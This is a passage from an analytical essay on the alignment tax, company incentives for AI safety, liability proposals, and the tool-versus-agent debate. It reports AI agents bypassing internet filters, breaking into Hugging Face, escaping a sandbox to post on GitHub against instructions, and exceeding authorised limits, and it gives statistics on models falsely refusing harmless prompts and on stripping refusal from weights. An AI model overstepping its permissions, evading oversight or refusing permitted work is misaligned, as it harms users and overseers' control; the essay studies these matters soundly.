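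Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for very powerful companies. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company going out of business afterwards would be little comfort. They propose keeping power dispersed and making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand accidents and attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they still prefer resilience to restrictions on what companies can release, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

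A different reason for optimism is the alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax. A windfall is an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to increase its profits within three to twelve months. RLHF is the obvious example. Another candidate comes from Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant. Its customers stake their reputations on the answers, so Elicit breaks research tasks into small steps that people can check. Checking each step makes the product more accurate, and it might also let people supervise models so capable that no one can check their finished work.

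Companies don't need a regulator to make them adopt a safety improvement that also raises profits, but they do have to find it. Start-ups mostly look for improvements close to what they already sell, and they have reason to keep a profitable discovery secret, so a good method may spread slowly. Public concern can also make safety profitable, and Volvo used the safety of its cars to sell them for decades. However, each profitable improvement reduces only the dangers it happens to address, so making research steps checkable, for example, won't stop anyone from stealing the model.

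Millidge goes further and argues that companies can afford safety even when it doesn't pay. A small alignment tax is intolerable only in a market so competitive that companies have no money or time to spare. In 2023, he expected a few conservative technology giants to dominate AI and form a cosy oligopoly. Neither OpenAI nor Google seemed to be in a desperate hurry. He thought OpenAI had almost certainly held GPT-4 back for many months before partially releasing it through Microsoft's Bing, and that Google had many unreleased language models.

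The model of the AGI race gives Millidge some support, because in it fewer competitors make for a safer race, and when there are few, extra resources can improve safety. But having money to spare doesn't give a company a reason to spend it on safety. An oligopolist worth $100 billion would still refuse the $5 billion measure unless its managers wanted it for reasons other than profit. Millidge himself thinks governments should impose alignment taxes, as they do on nuclear power.

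### What industry may leave undone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, expects companies to do some kinds of safety research eagerly and neglect others. In a 2020 survey of research areas, Critch scored each one out of 10 for how much it helps to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected it had been in 2015, how neglected it was in 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective. These are seven of his ten areas:

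| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (finding out what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Training several AIs to interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
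| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Advertisers have always wanted to know what people want, so Critch expected preference learning to get plenty of attention. He thought it would most likely be used to make products that people would buy and advertisements they would click on. He even thought that progress in alignment could do harm, because it lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. If he is right, the profits from RLHF come with a loss of negotiating time that nobody's accounts include.

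He expected industry to neglect harm that arises from many parties at once. Courts find it easier to define and punish a harm when somebody is clearly responsible. Suppose 50 landlords each use an AI agent to set rents, and the agents learn to match one another's increases. The tenants pay more, even though every agent does what its owner wants and no landlord has conspired with another. Better alignment between each agent and its owner wouldn't help the tenants.

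Rare failures add up in a similar way. In Critch's example, people use AI for a million operations, any one of which could lead to disaster. For even a 55% chance that all of them are safe, each must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe. As with the one-in-a-trillion risk in the last section, someone buying a single operation would have little reason to pay for that much safety.

By 2026, Critch's forecast for preference learning looked right, since RLHF had become a standard part of building commercial models. Companies were also running agents in large groups, as he expected. His forecast for accountability is plausible too. The EU now requires some incident reports, but many of developers' safety promises remain voluntary. Nobody can check Critch's scores exactly by counting papers or researchers, because the scores partly reflect how much work he would like to see.

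### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports but dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that holding back alone would cede ground to less responsible developers.

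That reasoning doesn't involve customers or the law. It may well be sincere, but it fits a company in the middle row of the race table, which is careful only if its rivals are. The change also shows how little a voluntary pledge binds a company, since Anthropic could withdraw the promise once keeping it became a disadvantage.

OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. In August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after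 agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the same pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites over the summer.

These incidents mainly threatened outsiders, so customers had little reason to demand a pause. Concern for reputation and fear of the law are more likely motives, particularly for the second pause, since by then a US senator had opened an inquiry into the break-in. A belief that pausing was right may also have played a part. But the pauses came after the accidents, which is too late for the kind of accident that worries Critch.

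OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers and everyone else largely share an interest in avoiding this fault. A company that uses an agent to tidy one database doesn't want it to open another, and neither do the people whose records are in the second one. The decision fits Millidge's view that a leading developer is in a position to wait, but we can't infer from it whether OpenAI would have waited over a fault that hurt only people who weren't its customers.

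Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed slowing AI development across the industry. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

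It makes sense that Anthropic acted alone only on the evaluators. A company can let inspectors in without falling far behind, but slowing down puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals slow down too. Amodei seems to see the problem similarly. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls for both voluntary action by companies and government action that binds everyone. In another essay from 2026, Amodei describes policy machinery as "slow and rickety" and worries that even the early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

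Companies don't need to be especially public-spirited to ask for such rules. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy, observes that common constraints reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety. Narayanan, by contrast, has said in remarks published by O'Reilly that AI safety doesn't require extraordinary steps such as a pause. But the events of 2026 suggest that some of the companies closest to the technology no longer think ordinary steps are enough.

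### What liability and audit laws would change

Weil would make developers strictly liable for some AI harms, so that a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. He would also change how courts use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Since nobody can collect damages after a big enough catastrophe, he wants courts to make developers pay for that risk when a smaller, related accident happens.

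Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. If the company will pay only after the accident, the court must charge it $10.1 billion for its expected payment to equal the total expected harm of $101 million. A company worth $100 billion can pay that amount, which consists of $100 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages.

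This works only if smaller accidents tend to come first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles the largest risks badly when warning shots are unlikely. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that cost it money and do little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil would therefore give most weight to cases where the precautions that prevent the small accident also make the large one less likely. Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which is that strict liability could make insurance against injury so much more expensive for the people it protects that they would end up worse off, even if it made AI somewhat safer.

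Friedman proposes that if one leading AI company can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should have to cover the rest, with the riskier companies paying more. If six companies worth $100 billion each shared the liability in the earlier example, they could lose $600 billion between them, and their combined expected loss would be $6 billion, more than the $5 billion cost of the safety measure. The measure would still reduce the expected loss of the company that built the system by only $1 billion, but its five rivals would have good reason to press it to pay for the measure, or to contribute themselves. The six companies' combined wealth would still cover less than 1% of the harm.

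*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against such catastrophes and charge each a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including some from the companies, would estimate the risks under a scoring system designed to reward honest answers. In the example, a fee equal to the full expected loss would be $1 trillion. The company couldn't pay that, so it would have to buy the $5 billion measure or give up the system. The proposal depends heavily on the estimates, since an error of a tenth of a percentage point would change the fee by $100 billion.

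Audit laws would address the other two conditions. An auditor with access to a developer's models and records could tell buyers what they can't find out themselves. If every developer had to pass the same audit before a release, none could get ahead by skipping it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Even a compulsory audit would catch only the faults that current tests can detect.

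Auditors, courts and insurers would need to know what has gone wrong. The EU AI Act requires developers to report some incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that, without a purposeful reading of the law, incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported. It gives two other examples of the danger of underreporting, including a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

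Legislators are also unlikely to require something that companies can plausibly call impossible. Critch therefore thinks computer scientists can help existential safety most by developing solutions before governments demand them. A working method for tracing harm through many agents might have no buyers today, but it would make it much harder for a company to argue that a law requiring one would be impossible to follow.

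## Does making a model safer reduce its performance?

A company can object that a feasible safety measure would make its product worse. Researchers check this by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the score before training minus the score after. If a model answers 80% of general questions correctly before training and 77% afterwards, the tax is three points. If it answers 82% correctly afterwards, the tax is minus two. Some researchers instead record any gain as a tax of zero.

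### InstructGPT and the effect of size

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that learned from human ratings, gave an early measurement. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But plain RLHF had made the model worse at several standard tests. OpenAI's remedy was to mix in pre-training: while the model learned from the ratings, it also kept practising on the ordinary text that GPT-3 had learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these scores for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

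| Test | GPT-3 | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Passage questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The remedy eliminated a performance loss of nearly 18 points on the first test and left a loss of about three points on translation. It helped much less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the plain RLHF model 13.1 and the remedied model 15.2. The size of the loss therefore depends partly on how testers write the prompt.

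OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. On the smallest model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the scores, and it made the answers worse as measured by the ratings.

The remedy roughly doubled the time that the reinforcement learning took, but the whole stage used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.) The training gave OpenAI's customers much of what they wanted. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

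InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing what users asked, even when the request was harmful or offensive, so it was not safer in every way. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness in the training data. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 just produced more questions of the same kind, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of tips. On an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1, InstructGPT scored 0.20 and GPT-3 0.23 when the prompt asked for respectful text. When it asked for offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 0.29.

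In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) made harmlessness a separate goal from helpfulness. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into doing harm and chose the more harmful reply, to show what it should avoid. The team used both sets of choices to train models of up to 52 billion parameters.

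The small models got worse at a wide range of language tests, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tasks given without examples and did about as well as before on tasks given with them. A trivia quiz was the one exception. Models already specialised in code also got better at programming. Bai and colleagues conclude that, for large models, whether alignment training compromises capability has "an almost-categorical no" as its answer. Experiments on small models alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. Bai and colleagues suspect that larger models do better because they forget less of what they knew when they learn something new. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* had reported a similar result in 2021 for more modest interventions.

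RLHF improved performance without examples but not with them, which suggests that it mainly taught these models to recognise what task a prompt contained. Wentworth had seen GPT-3 struggle with this. Recognising the task better improves the product even if the model has learned no new skill.

Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helping and avoiding harm. A scoring model trained only to pick the more helpful reply did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful one, and a model trained only to pick the less harmful reply did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to somebody planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. But a scoring model trained on both tasks could learn to reward both helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of dangerous ones.

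### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied what happens when a developer adds safety training after training a model to reason. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model others had built from a Qwen model, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals followed a short, fixed line of thought, and the other, from a dataset called SafeChain, followed long reasoning. The accuracy figures below are averages across three tests of mathematics and science, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

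| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model both much better at hard problems and much more willing to give harmful answers. Training on the short refusals then nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before the reasoning training. On a mathematics competition, it went from solving 12 of the 30 problems to 4. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight chips, so almost all of its drawback was lost performance.

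SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points for each point it took off the rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.52 for the short refusals. But its results varied between models. On a reasoning model from DeepSeek, it lowered the score on a graduate-level science test by only one point while reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, it lowered the score on the same test by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

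Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. That is a fair reading of their results, but their training method was crude. The short refusals all included the same brief reasoning, which may have taught the model to stop reasoning on every task. The safety training also included no other kinds of task, whereas OpenAI had removed much of InstructGPT's performance loss by continuing the model's earlier training alongside the new training.

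Researchers have since tried gentler methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning before safety training begins. Another averages the model's weights from before and after alignment. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this worked best in an earlier comparison of remedies, though a slight loss remained. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) moves part of the alignment work earlier by adding synthetic documents about alignment to the training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts the difficulty of fitting a new method into a developer's existing process as part of the tax, which seems right because that difficulty can delay a release.

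*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim, that its method effectively eliminates the tax. At each step of training, the method calculates one small change to the model's weights that would make it safer and another that would make it reason better. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. For example, if the safety change were an arrow pointing three units east and one unit south, where north means better reasoning, the method would drop the southward unit and keep the three eastward ones. The model also trains on mathematics, coding and other subjects throughout.

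In their own tests, the average score for general ability rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Average safety scores rose from 31 to 83 for the 1.5-billion model and from 44 to 93 for the 7-billion model. These results are very good compared with those of Huang and colleagues, but "eliminates" is too strong, because the 7-billion model lost six points on a coding test and its small gains on other tests made up for less than half of that. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, also lost 1.3 points on a broad test of knowledge.

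A developer pays for safety training once per model, but the cost of a filter that checks every request grows with use. If the filter needs a tenth as much computing power as the model, it adds 10% to the computing cost of every answer, including answers to harmless requests such as one for a recipe. Testing the model without the filter would not measure this added cost.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

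A model can keep all its ability in mathematics and still annoy customers by refusing ordinary requests. A programmer who asks how to kill a process, for example, only wants to stop a program. Sun and colleagues measured these false refusals with three sets of harmless prompts that look sensitive. The table gives their results for several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, with the average score on two safety tests.

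| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1, an earlier method | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1, another earlier method | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples added | 22.3% | 96.0 |

Adding harmless examples to the training more than halved the false refusals and lowered the safety score by three points. The model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as it had at the start. Its general scores seem to come from the version trained without the harmless examples, because the safety scores reported with them match that version's. If so, the model that lost almost no reasoning performance was refusing nearly half of the harmless prompts.

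The researchers picked the prompts because they look dangerous, so an ordinary customer would see far fewer refusals. If 1% of a company's harmless requests resemble these prompts, a rise in the refusal rate from 4.7% to 22.3% adds about 18 refusals per 10,000 harmless requests. A firm that sells chatbots to recipe writers could ignore that. But if a firm's customers are toxicologists, half of their harmless requests might look dangerous, and its chatbot would then refuse about 880 more per 10,000.

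Counting refusals also misses answers that only become less useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with copies that had mostly lost the ability to refuse. Making such a copy involves finding the direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to refusing, then changing the weights so that the model can no longer use it. Another AI model judged whether the original or the copy gave the more helpful answer to harmless but sensitive-looking prompts, in English and five other languages. Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost as the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins.

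False refusals explained most of the performance loss on the hardest set of prompts, but little of how the loss differed between languages on the other two sets. Both models usually answered the prompts in those two sets, but the normal model left out practical detail or covered less of the topic. A customer would easily miss this loss, since nobody tells her what is missing.

Safety training mostly reduced performance more in other languages than in English, and in many of them it also gave users weaker protection from harmful answers. In Chinese, protection was often about as strong as in English, but the performance loss was still larger. Qwen3 lost little performance in some languages, but only because its safety training hardly took effect there. A small loss can therefore mean either that a developer has reconciled safety with usefulness or that the training added little safety. *EvalSafetyGap*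 (2026), a survey of the field, sensibly recommends measuring safety, user preference and task performance together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

### What these experiments count as safety

Most of these studies measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests, or by how a person or another AI model rates its text. The ratings can be odd. For example, Huang and colleagues treat a question asking for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word" as harmful. After SafeChain training, their model still answered with vulgar words but no longer gave the correct one.

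Sun and colleagues also assess the reasoning that comes before an answer, which is useful because an answer can be harmless by luck. DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers to 94.6% of one set of risky prompts, but its reasoning passed the safety check only 38.0% of the time. Their training raised these figures to 98.8% and 73.0%. However, the training rewards the model for writing an explicit safety assessment, so a better reasoning score could mean that the model understands the danger or that it has learned to write the expected paragraph.

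Cotra's imagined model, which behaves well wherever raters can check, would do very well on all of these tests. The tests involve no tools, no access to a company's servers and no long jobs during which an agent could find a reason to get around its restrictions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a task, and a good record of refusing rude or criminal questions would have been little help in predicting the break-in. Preventing that sort of behaviour could reduce performance more or less than training a model to refuse such questions does. A developer might have to restrict what an agent can reach, as in the permission filter example, and the agent would then finish fewer jobs.

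Yoon and colleagues also show that the safety gained can be fragile, since anyone with a model's weights can make a copy that rarely refuses and keeps most of its abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against concluding from such experiments that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the end of a model. But these experiments mostly measured refusal, so the small performance losses they found mainly reflect the effect of adding a behavior that a user with the weights can remove.

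### A geometric model of the tax

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to explain why safety training harms some abilities and spares others. When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Training moves the point, and the change in safety or in a capability is how far the point moves in the corresponding direction.

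Let *v* be an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction. All the capability directions together span a smaller space inside the large one, which Young calls the capability subspace. The tax rate τ (tau) is the squared length of the shadow, or projection, that *v* casts on this subspace:

τ = ‖*P v*‖²,

where *P* is the operation that casts the shadow. With only one capability, at an angle α to safety, the shadow's length is the size of cos α, so τ = cos² α. At 90 degrees the directions have nothing in common and the rate is 0. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5 and the rate is 0.25. At 0 degrees the directions are the same and the rate is 1.

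Suppose training can move the point by a distance of at most 1, because developers penalise larger changes. If the capability has to stay the same, the largest possible safety gain is √(1 − τ). At 60 degrees, where the rate τ is 0.25, that is 0.87, so the developer can get 87% of the greatest possible safety gain without losing any capability. A rate of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability. The table adds two wider angles and shows what happens when the developer cares only about safety and moves the full distance in that direction.

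| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability fixed | Change in capability if only safety counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column shows a problem with calling τ a tax. Squaring removes the minus sign, so 60 degrees and 120 degrees get the same rate, although capability improves at 60 and suffers at 120. Young writes that at a rate of 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the paper's own equations, this is true at 180 degrees, but at 0 degrees, where the rate is also 1, safety and capability rise together. It would be more accurate to say that τ measures how closely the two are connected. Elsewhere the paper does allow for a negative tax, in which improving capability also improves safety to some extent.

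Young divides the tax rate into two parts. The first comes from the subject matter and doesn't shrink as the model grows. For example, knowing how to make useful chemicals overlaps with knowing how to make dangerous ones. The second arises because a model has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so even unrelated concepts overlap slightly. Under Young's assumptions, this second part is about *m*/*d*, where *m* is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident and *d* is the number of dimensions. If the first part is 0.2 and *m* is 100, the rate is about 0.3 for a model with 1,000 dimensions and about 0.21 for one with 10,000.

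Young expects the performance lost to safety to shrink with model size for arithmetic and translation, and to level off for chemistry and persuasive writing. Safety might therefore become separable, in the engineering sense, from some abilities as models grow, but not from others.

The paper derives all of this and runs no experiments. It shows that several earlier results fit the geometry, but says they are not evidence for it, since many other models would fit them too. A test would measure the angles before safety training and then check whether the abilities with the highest predicted tax rates changed the most. Bai and colleagues found that the tax falls as models get larger, which is encouraging for Young, but their own explanation, that large models forget less, would account for it equally well. Plain RLHF lowered InstructGPT's translation scores by 9.7 points for the smallest model,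 5.5 for the middle one and 13.4 for the largest. That is only weak evidence against Young's prediction, because OpenAI was training mainly for helpfulness and a loss of points is not the same as a tax rate.

Young also assumes that someone has found the right safety direction. Researchers are best at finding the direction for refusal, and a model could move far along it with almost no loss of performance without becoming any less likely to deceive its owner.

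### Could the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers think that safety techniques can make a model more useful overall. Their main example is GPT-4, which is both more useful and better aligned than the base model OpenAI made it from. They also point out that the leading AI companies all adopted RLHF, including those with little apparent interest in preventing catastrophe, because a chatbot without it couldn't compete.

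Critics reply that the comparison mixes two kinds of training. Training GPT-4 to answer questions made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while training it to refuse some of them made it less dangerous and perhaps slightly less useful. The gain in usefulness from the first is so large that it hides any loss from the second. Measuring how much the refusals reduce usefulness would require comparing GPT-4 with a version trained only to be helpful. InstructGPT gives some idea of what such a version would be like, since it was much more useful than GPT-3 and also much more willing to explain how to shoplift.

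Another critic describes what a positive alignment tax would look like. The base model would be hard to work with but sometimes brilliant, and would occasionally hide a back door in its code. The aligned model would reliably write mediocre code with no back doors. The critic argues that a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so improving it on both counts is little evidence about whether safety reduces performance.

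Another objection is that alignment work can improve a product and still impose a tax, if the company could have bought a larger improvement with the same money. This objection was weak in 2022, because InstructGPT's training raised raters' opinions of the model more than making it 100 times larger did. It is stronger once every company has done that training and could spend its next dollar on teaching the model either to reason better or to refuse harmful requests.

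The most important reply is that people use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities:

- how much work on alignment reduces the usefulness of AI, on average;
- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one;
- how much harder transformative AI is to build, on average, if it turns out safe than if one doesn't know whether it will be safe.

Everything in this section measures the first quantity or something close to it. It can be negative while the other two are positive. Suppose alignment work makes today's chatbots 10% more useful, and suppose there are three designs that might lead to transformative AI:

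| Design | Years of work | Safe? | Chance that developers build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | No | 60% |
| B | 12 | Yes | 10% |
| C | 16 | Yes | 30% |

The nearest safe design takes two years longer than the nearest dangerous one. The average time, weighted by each design's chances, is 12 years for all three designs and 15 for the two safe ones, so the last quantity, the difference between these averages, is three years. Happier chatbot customers wouldn't change either gap, and neither would a technique that improved every kind of AI and took a year off each design, though design A would then arrive after nine years instead of ten.

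The researchers who hope for a negative tax accept this. They are looking for techniques that add ability only by making a system safer, so that a competitor can't take the ability without the safety. If such a technique cut three years from the time needed to build designs B and C, but not A, B would be the quickest to build, and even a company that cared only about winning would have a reason to choose it.

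## Do the features that make an AI valuable also make it dangerous?

Refusal tests measure what a model writes, but the agents that companies now sell also take actions. They work on a job for hours or days without asking permission, and they can use a browser, an email account or a company's servers. Customers pay more for each of these features, and each one increases the harm a mistake can do.

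### What autonomy is worth

Suppose an accounting job takes 200 steps. Software suggests each step, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends a minute checking it and carrying it out, so the job costs $200 in wages. If an agent carries out the steps itself and the employee spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, wages fall to $15, so the firm would pay up to $185 more for the agent than for the software. Suppose also that one suggested step in 10,000 would do serious harm, and that the employee stops nine out of ten of those when she approves each step. Removing her approval of each step then saves $185 per job but raises the chance of serious harm from about 0.2% to about 2%.

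The same is largely true of access to tools. An agent can't pay a firm's suppliers if it can only read the accounts, but the access it needs to pay them would also let it pay a fraudster.

Longer jobs add a different danger, because they make forbidden shortcuts worth looking for. If finding a way around a restriction takes an hour and halves the remaining work, an agent would save 19 hours on a 40-hour job but lose time on a 30-minute one.

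OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tried it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model kept trying where earlier models had given up, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, and posted its results on GitHub.

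The post contained a real improvement, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The model had disobeyed its owner, but it had also helped the other contestants. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company writes that the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

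### Karnofsky's proposal

One response is to build AI that works out what to do but doesn't act on it. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in a review of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making superhuman AI friendly to people. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve an aim, given their data. A tool then explains the action to a person, while an agent carries it out.

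Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. The program has no goal that tricking her into taking the first route would serve. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, and he expected advanced AI to work this way by default because practically all software already did.

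In the opening section's terms, this is an engineering claim that the calculation supplies most of the value and the execution most of the risk, so a programmer can keep the calculation and replace the execution. To the objection that a tool might have to act to collect data, Karnofsky answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and report what further data would help, or use a small set of simple actions that people had already judged safe.

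He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that a programmer that greedy would not take the time to use the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was security to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This assumes that building an agent is obviously reckless, but it has since become an ordinary business decision, which is much harder to treat as a security problem.

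Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year. He pointed out that most software acts without a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without input from the driver, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. Programmers keep a person involved when her advice justifies the extra time and effort, which it usually doesn't.

His main objection was that explaining a plan is difficult too. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason was a search through billions of possible sequences. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but people might be unable to verify that the protein would fold as predicted. The user then has to take the advice on faith, so her approval does little to make it safe. A designer could instruct the program to give only advice that people understand, but would then have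 to define "understand" precisely enough for a machine.

A program can also affect the world without acting directly. Suppose a bank's customers trust a program that is scored on the accuracy of its predictions. If it predicts that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A more reassuring prediction might also have come true. A program that picks whichever answer is easiest to make true is influencing events through its users. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

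Karnofsky's proposal still helps when a person can judge the advice, as when a driver can see that a route ends in a lake. Judging the advice gets harder as the tool becomes more valuable, because people will pay most for advice they couldn't have worked out themselves.

### Whether tools can compete

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents. A system takes actions when it decides what to look up, which calculation to run next and when to stop. Learning to choose these actions well will improve its answers, so it is useful even to an owner who only wants answers.

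A guessing game shows how large the difference can be. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and a program may ask ten questions of the form "Is it above *n*?" If it must choose all ten in advance, it can only narrow the possibilities to about 91 numbers. If it can choose each question after getting the last answer, it can always find the number, because each answer can halve the possibilities and ten halvings are enough for up to 1,024 numbers.

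The second program is more useful because it chooses its own actions, but it isn't dangerous, since it can only ask questions about a number. Karnofsky's list of safe actions would allow it. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for jobs where nobody can list the useful actions beforehand, such as repairing unfamiliar software.

*Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, that plan is likely to include letting the tool act. A good plan makes good use of the available resources, and the tool is one of them, probably the cleverest. A manager may follow the recommendation to let it act for sound business reasons.

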